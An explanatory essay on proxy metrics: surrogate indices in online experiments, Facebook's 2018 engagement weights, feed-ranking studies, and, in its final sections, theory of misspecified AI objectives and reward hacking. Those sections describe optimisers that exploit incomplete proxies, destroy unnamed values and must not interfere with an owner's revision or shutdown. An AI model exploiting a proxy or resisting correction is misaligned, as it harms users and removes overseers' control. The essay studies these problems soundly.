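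The best check is to wait for the real outcome and compare. Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training experiment in California that had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside and built an index from three other places. Using only Riverside's first six quarters of data, the index gave estimates close to the actual long-run effects. They hope researchers will build a library of such indices, each checked against several studies.

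Google's approach also deals with the noise. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict daily active users, the number of people who use a product each day, for a large recommendation system. They judged each short-term measure by how often it changed significantly in past experiments and how well its changes matched the later change in daily users. Measures that did well on one criterion tended to do badly on the other, so the researchers searched for weighted sums that were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other weights would improve one without worsening the other. People then chose one of these sums to use.

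They built their proxy from about 300 experiments and tested it on more than 500 later ones. It showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term count of daily users. When the long-term count changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the short-term count. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these experiments, although it did so in under 1 per cent of cases in other analyses. However, "long-term" meant the last week of a 30-day experiment, so the test could not detect harms that take longer to appear.

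### What happens when teams optimise the predictor

Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. Sigerson and colleagues give an example that one of their workshop participants called "metric gaming". Suppose that in past experiments, changes that brought more people back after 7 days also brought more back after 60. A team could send every user a notification every seven days. More people would return on the seventh day because of the notification, not because they liked the product, so 7-day returns might no longer predict 60-day returns. The help-desk manager broke the same kind of link when she set the software to close tickets automatically.

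Historical data can also give a measure the wrong weight from the start. People with more free time tend to use a service more now and to keep using it later, so the data exaggerate how much extra use today causes people to stay. In the worst case, short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox. At a search engine, the people who search most are probably also the most loyal. An index built from their records could reward extra queries, even though forcing people to search more drives them away.

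Such reversals seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. The experts at their workshop, who came from 15 platforms and 4 universities, mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects have the same sign. But they named changes to content quality or relevance, such as the one at Bing, among the exceptions. There is also less evidence on harmful changes, because companies usually stop an experiment early when it is going badly.

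Zito and colleagues recommend checking a proxy with a holdback, a group of users who receive none of the changes the company launched because of that proxy. If the proxy is working, everyone else should have more daily use than this group. Google also refits the weights every five or six months. But daily use stays the fixed target, as contract renewals would at the help desk, so neither the refitting nor the holdback will show whether people return out of habit and regret it.

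### One agreed criterion or many measures

Supporters of a single criterion argue that it brings disagreements about trade-offs into the open. Suppose a change raises revenue by 2 per cent and lowers sessions per user by 0.5 per cent. The advertising team can call this a success while the search team calls it a failure. If the company has agreed to weight a 1 per cent change in sessions per user five times as heavily as a 1 per cent change in revenue, the score is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the company doesn't launch the change. Anyone who objects has to argue that five is the wrong weight, and has to accept the new weight in later experiments.

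Agreeing on the criterion beforehand also stops teams from judging success by whichever measure went up. They have plenty of reason to, since by Microsoft's count only a third of the ideas it tested improved the measures they were meant to. Kohavi and colleagues admit that people who have built a feature and want it to succeed tend to explain away bad early results.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which discusses practice at Spotify, notes, however, that designing a single criterion takes long research and strong agreement within the company, and that one criterion may not suit a varied business. A complicated formula can also leave experimenters unable to understand their own results. Spotify separates success metrics, which a change should improve, from guardrail metrics, which it should not harm.

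Using more measures makes false alarms more likely. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a test will show a difference one time in twenty even when the change does nothing. With 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Half of all false alarms look like improvements, so a team that can claim success on any measure has about a 40 per cent chance of doing so when the change has no effect. Real measures often move together, which usually lowers these figures but doesn't remove the problem.

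The standard correction is to require stronger evidence from each measure. Testing all 20 at a significance level of 0.25 per cent brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5 per cent, but it makes real effects easier to miss. A test that would have detected a particular harm 80 per cent of the time now detects it only about 41 per cent of the time.

If the company instead names one success measure in advance and uses the other 19 as guardrails, a lucky rise in one of the 19 no longer counts as a success. But if any significant fall in a guardrail blocks the launch, about 38 per cent of harmless changes will still be stopped by chance. Loosening the limits would let more real harm through, while having a person review every alarm takes staff time. A platform that ran 10,000 experiments a year with such reviews would have to check almost 5,000 false alarms, even if none of its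 changes had any effect.

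## Social media feeds ranked by engagement and by other signals

Bing's experiments helped Microsoft decide whether to launch a change. A social media company also builds a measure of success into the product itself, because software has to choose which posts to put at the top each time someone opens the app. Most platforms choose by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will click on, watch, reply to or share a post.

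For each post, models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that this particular user will react in each of several ways. The software multiplies every probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Here p₁ might be the chance of a like and w₁ the number of points the company gives for a like. Twitter's April 2023 formula used ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok's formula reportedly used predictions of how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

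Suppose a feed ranks two posts by how likely the user is to like or comment on them. One is a friend's holiday photo, with a 40 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a comment. The other is an insulting claim about a political party, with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a comment. If a like is worth 1 point and a comment 5, the photo scores 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 and the claim scores 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, so the photo ranks first. If a comment is worth 15 points instead, the photo scores 0.70 and the claim 1.00, so the claim ranks first. The order switches when a comment is worth more than 7.5 points, even though the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

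### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the managers of its News Feed a new goal. Until then they had tried to show people relevant posts, and now they were to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. He cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected time on the site and some measures of engagement to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal story based on leaked documents, describe another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

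The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text, was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, which draws on the same leak, gives 15 points for an ordinary comment and 30 for a comment, message or reshare with a photo, video or link. Further multipliers depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

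Before Facebook settled these weights, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a news report on the website of KEYT, a Californian television station. Respondents cared more about whom they were interacting with than about the type of interaction. The ranking also drew on more than 10,000 variables, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter summary of the leaked documents.

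But the formula gave almost all its points to engagement, and it treated a comment as a good sign whatever the comment said. An internal Facebook report of December 2019 noted that people who commented to complain about a post did not know that the software would count their comments as meaningful engagement and show them more of the same. In the example of the two posts, a user who writes "this is disgusting" under the political claim makes similar claims more likely to appear in future.

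The change did some of what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved, though time on the site had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

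Publishers and political parties adapted quickly, which is an adversarial effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed post about white people drew 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed for writing it. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative.

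*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes since 2017. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a staff member's warning that this could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In November 2019 a Facebook researcher reported that shares and "angry" and "haha" reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and false health claims. CBS News found that Facebook then cut the weight of "angry" from 5 to 1.5, and to zero in September 2020.

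A blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the five-point weight mainly promoted posts that people loved. This is a fair point about the feed as a whole, but a ranking compares individual posts, and a post that drew mostly anger got as many points per reaction as one that drew mostly love.

Facebook found it harder to change a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share it or comment on it. In early tests, reducing this part for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Staff wanted to extend it to all other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it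 "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which in effect meant that a correction to MSI could be rejected for lowering MSI. In an undated internal note, Facebook staff proposed making the wider change in countries at risk of violence or unrest, partly because the software that recognised political posts missed many of them there. They planned to check the effect on misinformation and on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

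Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with this. Much of the evidence against the change comes from interested parties, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own tone. The company's tests on false content are harder to dismiss. In August 2021, more than three years after the change, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

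### Why people click on things they don't want

What went wrong at Facebook can be explained without its business motives. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The paper introduces the model with the example of a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

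In the model, each user has a reflective side, which decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item tempts the impulsive side and the user goes on to the next one, whatever the reflective side wants. An item is worth v on average until the reflective side has had enough, and nothing afterwards. The time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. The expected number of items per visit, T, and the user's expected net benefit, S, are

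T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose that q = 0.9, v = 1.2 and W = 1. If nothing tempts the impulsive side, p is zero, and the user looks at 10 items and gains 0.2 from each, for a benefit of 2. More tempting content raises p. At p = ½ the user looks at 11 items, but the last one is a waste of time, so the benefit falls to 1. At p = ⅔ the user looks at 12 items and the benefit is zero. If the platform raises p any further, the reflective side stops opening the app and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the starting numbers, if the platform can change only p, the value that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

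Longer visits can also be good for the user. If the platform had found content that stayed interesting for longer, so that the reflective side wanted 12 items, the user would again look at 12 and the benefit would be 2.4. The platform can't tell from the length of the visit alone which of these changes it has made.

Tempting content may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, for instance as v = 1.2 + 0.4p, the benefit climbs from 2 to 3 as p goes from zero to ½, then falls, reaching zero when visits average about 15 items. A platform would therefore help its users by raising engagement a little, but would leave them with no benefit if it raised engagement as far as possible.

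The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that users can accurately predict how much they will get from a visit and that items are independent of one another. It gives a reason to prefer return visits to time spent as a measure, as Bing did, because the user's reflective side decides whether to come back. But the user in the example keeps coming back until the visits are worthless, so return visits may give little warning that their value is falling. Platforms also observe likes, comments and shares, but these help only if the reflective side influences them more than it influences watching.

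### Twitter's ranking compared with what users said they wanted

If impulse drives much of engagement, people who stop to think about each post should prefer different posts from those ranked highest. Milli and colleagues, whose audit appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025, tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while covering the page so that they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

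The chronological tweets serve as a baseline because they reflect the user's own choice of whom to follow. The researchers measured differences from it in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological tweets. Twitter's ranking chose tweets whose authors seemed angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Its choices were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24, and made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the ranking favoured emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

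Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so users were spending more time with a selection of political tweets that they rated lower.

Milli and colleagues then used the same answers to build a third timeline. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 for indifference and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest of the roughly twenty tweets. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side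 remained about as common. Users' reported feelings about each side did not differ significantly between this timeline and Twitter's.

So people may want a one-sided feed even on reflection. A platform that gave them one would respect their wishes but might make them less familiar with their opponents. The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally scored tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other side, rather than at random as in the original version. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. It worked because many tweets had equal scores, so the second standard could be applied without overriding anyone's stated preference.

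The third timeline was drawn from only about twenty tweets, and Twitter's ranking had already selected about half of them. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil tweets from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets one at a time in a survey rather than while reading a feed.

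### Asking viewers whether they are satisfied

YouTube has partly shifted from ranking videos by viewers' behaviour to ranking them by stated preferences. By its own account, it at first recommended videos people were likely to click on, which favoured misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it put more weight on watch time, reasoning that viewers abandon a video that disappoints them. But people can also watch for a long time and regret it, so YouTube later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It trained a model on these ratings to predict how other viewers would have rated videos, and used the predictions alongside clicks and watch time.

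Answers to such questions are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), by Li, He and other engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a single question at the bottom of the player, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Viewers can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Because questions interrupt people, the company shows one on only about 0.5 per cent of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2 per cent of those. A million views therefore produce a million watch times, but only about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers.

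The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose heavy and light users each account for half of all views. Heavy users answer 4 per cent of the questions and are satisfied with 80 per cent of videos, while light users answer 1 per cent and are satisfied with 40 per cent. The raw answers give a satisfaction rate of 72 per cent, when the true rate is 60 per cent. Analysts can correct this by giving each light user's answer four times the weight, a method called inverse propensity weighting. It works only if the light users who answer resemble the light users who don't. It also can't recover the opinions of people who never saw the question. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it misses those who swiped away at once.

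A few answers can easily disappear among millions of clicks when one model learns from both. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate branch of their model to predict the answers, and block the much more plentiful behavioural data from altering it. The main branch learns to rank videos from behaviour. An additional training term then pushes its ranking towards the order that the questionnaires support. Training minimises

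L = L_main + λ₁L_satis + λ₂L_align,

where L_main is the error in predicting behaviour, L_satis is the error in predicting answers, and L_align is larger when the main ranking disagrees with the answers. The model keeps learning as new answers arrive, so a change in what viewers say can change what it recommends. Engineers still choose λ₁ and λ₂, and with them how much the answers count.

That choice can decide whether a survey changes which post ranks first, and a company could truthfully say that it uses surveys either way. In the example of the two posts, with comments worth 15 points, the insulting claim scored 1.00 and the photo 0.70. Suppose a model predicts a 70 per cent chance that the user would say the photo was worth seeing, and a 20 per cent chance for the claim. If the company gives this prediction a weight of 0.5, the claim still ranks first, with 1.10 to the photo's 1.05. At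 a weight of 1, the photo ranks first, with 1.40 to the claim's 1.20.

Kuaishou tested its method for seven days in two parts of its service. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent respectively, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both. These results are encouraging, but they don't show what the company would do if satisfaction and watch time moved in opposite directions. A week is also short, as Bing's experiment with worse results showed. And the question covers one video at a time, so someone could be satisfied with every video and still regret spending an hour watching them.

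Users can also state their interests in advance. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes a daily newsletter whose subscribers rate 14 news topics on a five-point scale and can change their ratings at any time. The researchers wanted a new rating to noticeably change the stories a subscriber receives. They found little guidance on how to combine ratings with clicks, because the usual accuracy tests rarely measure whether a system follows users' stated preferences, so they judged the results largely by reading the recommendations.

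### Five other rankings on three platforms

Platforms still ranked feeds largely by engagement in 2026, according to Stray, Baker and colleagues in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). Their experiment tested what happens when a feed gives more weight to other signals. It focused mainly on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one.

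The researchers invited proposals for new rankings, chose three with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. They recruited Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer, and 17,095 of them installed a browser extension. The analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to a control group, which kept the platforms' usual order and was about twice as large as each of the other groups. The experiment ran for six months around the November 2024 presidential election.

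Whenever a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned the new version in half a second. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, so that any delay would affect everyone equally.

| Ranking | Change to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that software rates highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
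| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy stereotypes, such as liberals taking a typically conservative view |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to value |
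| Add News | Inserts posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources, matched to the user's interests |

In Diverse Approval, the language model gives each post a score from 1 to 5 for each party. The post's overall score is the lower of the two, and it must be at least 3 for the post to be included. Enthusiasm from one party therefore can't make up for dislike from the other, as it could in a weighted sum. For example, a post that Republicans would rate 5 and Democrats 1 has the same average as a post that both would rate 3, but only the second is included.

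Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points. Affective polarisation in the United States has been rising by about 0.6 points a year, so this reverses about two and a half years of that rise. People felt a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranking reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, and "Add News" reduced it by 0.044. The estimates for the other three rankings also showed reductions, but these could easily be due to chance.

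These effects are small, and the overall result was significant only at the 5 per cent level. With ten main outcomes, one false positive at that level would not be surprising. The result is more credible because Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar drop of 2.1 points when they reduced hostile political content on X for ten days. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found that chronological feeds and removing reshares had no effect on polarisation, but those experiments did not add the kind of content that this study did. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence or well-being. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

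Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Diverse Approval was the exception on X, where it reduced active time. If X's own ranking had already maximised active time, an outside change should not have raised it. At least for these users, there seems to have been room to increase engagement and reduce polarisation together. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in its post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it doesn't know why X differed.

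The rankings also made users' experiences on the platforms slightly worse. An index covering things like meaningful connections, useful information and upsetting content fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes were mostly responsible, with drops of 0.068 and 0.064. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that these rankings may have removed posts that users valued. Add News did about as well as any ranking on polarisation but worst on experience, so a company that ranked purely by satisfaction surveys might well have dropped it. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had no significant effect on experience, which makes it more attractive than Add News.

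A desktop extension can test rankings that no platform has agreed to try, but most social media use happens on phones, where the extension couldn't change the feed. Participants therefore saw each ranking during only part of their social media use. Changes in active time are also hard to interpret, because someone who spends less time on Facebook on a desktop may be spending more on a phone. The sample leaned Democratic, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

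The extension also changed only the participants' feeds. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopts such a ranking, partly because less polarised users share less polarising posts and partly because journalists and politicians would adjust what they write. Those adjustments could help or do harm. During the experiment, nobody had a reason to tailor posts to the software that rated them, whereas publishers after 2018 had strong reasons to tailor theirs to Facebook's. The software was also imperfect, and the researchers had to drop a measure of nuance after discovering that it mostly picked out long comments. On a platform that used it, people could have gained reach by writing longer comments.

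Some of the team are now building tools for Bluesky, a social network on which users can choose between feeds made by different people. According to Prosocial Ranking Challenge, users will be able to pick a ranking of this kind or create their own. Someone who dislikes the results could then switch to a different formula. On Facebook in 2018, an angry comment would instead have added 15 points to the post's ranking score.

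## A robot told only part of what matters

No feed-ranking formula includes everything users care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask how much harm an omission can do when a powerful system optimises what the formula includes. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can name only J of them, fewer than L, in a robot's objective. Some attributes are hard to measure, and listing them all would take too long. The attributes also share limited resources such as time, money or screen space, so at some point the robot can only raise one by lowering another. Multitask pay involves the same competition, but unlike the contractor, the robot has no reason to protect anything its objective leaves out.

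In one of the paper's examples, a company running a recommender system cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the system optimises, the total climbs to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1 as revenue and engagement keep rising and the other two fall to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the total eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

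### Ten hours and two chores

The damage can be much worse. Suppose a household robot divides ten hours a day between cleaning, x, and cooking, y. Its owner's utility is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour on a chore adds less than the one before, and losing the last few minutes left for a chore greatly reduces her utility. The robot's objective includes only cleaning.

| Hours of cleaning | Hours of cooking | Owner's utility |
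|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the robot starts with two hours of cleaning, the owner gains at first, and she is no worse off than at the start until it reaches eight hours. Early results would therefore give her good reason to trust the objective. Beyond eight hours, every tenfold cut in cooking lowers her utility by about another 2.3, and it can fall without limit.

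Suppose we add gardening, z, so that utility is ln x + ln y + ln z. The best plan gives each chore three hours and twenty minutes, for a utility of 3.61. If the objective includes only cleaning and cooking, the robot takes time from gardening and splits it evenly between those two. Utility is 0.90 when gardening gets 0.1 hours, −1.39 at 0.01 hours and −3.69 at 0.001 hours. Including the second chore slows the damage, because a robot told only about cleaning would take time from two chores at once, but the loss still grows without limit as gardening time approaches zero.

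Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute its objective leaves out must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could still score higher by lowering one of those attributes slightly and using the freed resources to raise one the objective includes. This holds for any continuous objective that leaves out at least one attribute and increases with each one it includes.

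### When the loss has no limit

An attribute can reach its minimum without disaster. If the robot had to cook for at least an hour a day, utility could not fall below 2.20. If utility were x + y, it would be 10 no matter how the robot divided its time, so leaving out an attribute would do no harm.

A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. For every utility level u, the set of possible states of the world worth at least u must be compact, which here mainly means that it doesn't stretch out forever in any direction. Roughly speaking, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad. The utility x + y doesn't meet this condition, because a billion units gained on one attribute would make up for a billion lost on the other. If the condition holds and an unnamed attribute can fall far enough, every incomplete objective eventually brings utility down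 to u or lower, for any u.

The set is usually compact because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resources, which is 1/x and 1/y for the two chores. Under some technical conditions, the set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity keeps shrinking towards zero as the attribute grows. This is plausible for many things people care about. Unlimited loss is less plausible, since the owner of a robot that never cooks can order a takeaway. The theorem is more worrying for things that people can't easily replace, such as health.

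Another assumption of the model is that the attributes always compete for resources. In practice, a system may be using its resources badly, as X perhaps was in the experiment with alternative feeds, leaving room to improve several attributes at once. Some attributes also support each other, as when greater accuracy makes a chatbot more useful. All the attributes can therefore improve at first, but the theorem concerns what happens once no such gains remain.

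### Naming everything with the wrong weights

An objective can also mention every attribute and still misrepresent what people want. Neth raises this objection, which *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) discusses. The harm depends on the form of the objective. If the cleaning robot maximises 3 ln x + ln y, it cleans for 7.5 hours and cooks for 2.5, which gives the owner a utility of 2.93, close to the best possible 3.22. But if it maximises 3x + y, an hour of cleaning always scores more than an hour of cooking, so it cleans all day. The loss is again unlimited, even though the objective includes both chores.

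Even slightly wrong weights, such as those in 1.01x + y, lead to the same result. In a plain weighted sum, the last minute of cooking counts no more than the first, so nothing stops the robot from giving up cooking completely. Cross and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, some proxies are catastrophic even though they depend on every attribute.

They also consider an objective that is right about nearly every state of the world. In their example, two trains approach a junction where an AI controls two switches, with four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An objective that matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 will make a strong optimiser choose the crash. Cross and colleagues show that if people consider no state perfect, there is always a catastrophic objective that is wrong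 about only one state. With twenty switches, that would be one mistake among more than a million settings. If people do consider some states perfect, a catastrophic objective must also undervalue all of those.

This result concerns the worst possible mistake. Training that gets one setting in a million wrong will usually make a less damaging mistake. But if the mistake ranks a crash highest, a system that searches every setting will find that setting.

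### Leaving the rest alone, or revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every unnamed attribute constant. Suppose it starts with one hour of cleaning, five of cooking and four of gardening, which gives its owner a utility of 3.00. The objective names only cleaning and cooking, so the robot must leave gardening at four hours. It divides the other six hours equally between cleaning and cooking, and utility rises to 3.58, close to the best possible 3.61. As long as the unnamed attributes stay fixed and the objective values the named ones as the owner does, any gain in the score is an equal gain in her utility.

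The robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to get around this by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a reliable version to be hard to build. Guardrails like those in A/B tests limit damage only for the attributes that the company has thought to measure.

The other remedy is for the owner to check at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off. Checking alone isn't enough, because in the worst case the robot ruins something else for a tiny gain in cleaning before the first check, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, which lowers unnamed attributes only as much as it must to raise the named ones. The owner must name the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time. The robot must also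 change the world slowly enough that these attributes still matter most at the next check, and it must not interfere with her ability to revise the objective.

How quickly the robot shifts its time makes a big difference. Suppose it starts with two hours of cleaning and eight of cooking, and the owner checks every week. If it shifts one hour a week from cooking to cleaning, she can stop it at five hours of each, with a utility of 3.22. If it shifts one hour a day, it will be cleaning for nine hours and cooking for one by the first check, and utility will have fallen from 2.77 to 2.20.

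Revision can help even when the owner can name only one chore. If the robot spends one hour on cleaning, three on cooking and six on gardening, utility is 2.89, and she should name cleaning. In the worse case, the robot takes all the extra time from cooking. Once cleaning and cooking each get two hours, they matter equally to her, and the guarantee no longer holds because more cleaning at the expense of cooking would do harm. She stops the robot there, with a utility of 3.18, well short of 3.61. But a fixed objective that named two chores would eventually have left her much worse off.

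Combining the remedies gets her to the best plan. At each check, she names the chore she most wants more of and the one she can best spare, and the robot keeps the hours for the third unchanged. The robot starts with two hours of cleaning, two of cooking and six of gardening. It moves to 4, 2 and 4 hours, then to 3, 3 and 4, then to 3.5, 3 and 3.5. Her utility rises to 3.47, then 3.58, then 3.60, and keeps approaching 3.61. The robot must be efficient and able to hold the unnamed chore constant.

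Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume throughout that the owner can see every attribute and knows which one matters most to her. They leave for later work the cases where people are unsure what they want, reason badly or disagree with each other.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

Designers would not need to revise an objective if they could find a simple one that was safe under any amount of optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would require. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If J₁ is a policy's expected score on the proxy and J₂ its score on the true objective, the proxy is hackable when two available policies π and π′ satisfy

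J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy is unhackable if an increase in it never comes with a decrease in what people want.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Wrong weights can also be safe, as when the proxy counts each room as 1 but the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

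Most of these safe cases stop being safe if the robot can choose at random. Suppose all three rooms are worth 1 and the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective, so the owner prefers it even though it scores lower on the proxy.

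Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective rates every policy the same. The same result holds for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and all the policies that differ from it only by small changes in probabilities. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic therefore doesn't help.

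But if the system must choose from a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in this second theorem by excluding lists whose policies differ only along a single line, such as how often they clean the attic. A company could apply the idea by limiting its help-desk software to twelve approved replies. It would still have to find a safe proxy, and to be sure the proxy was safe, it would need to know a good deal about how customers would really rank the replies.

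The definition is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing proxy could be hackable because of a policy that solves climate change, even though a robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. Their theorem shows that a bad reversal is possible, but not that training will produce one.

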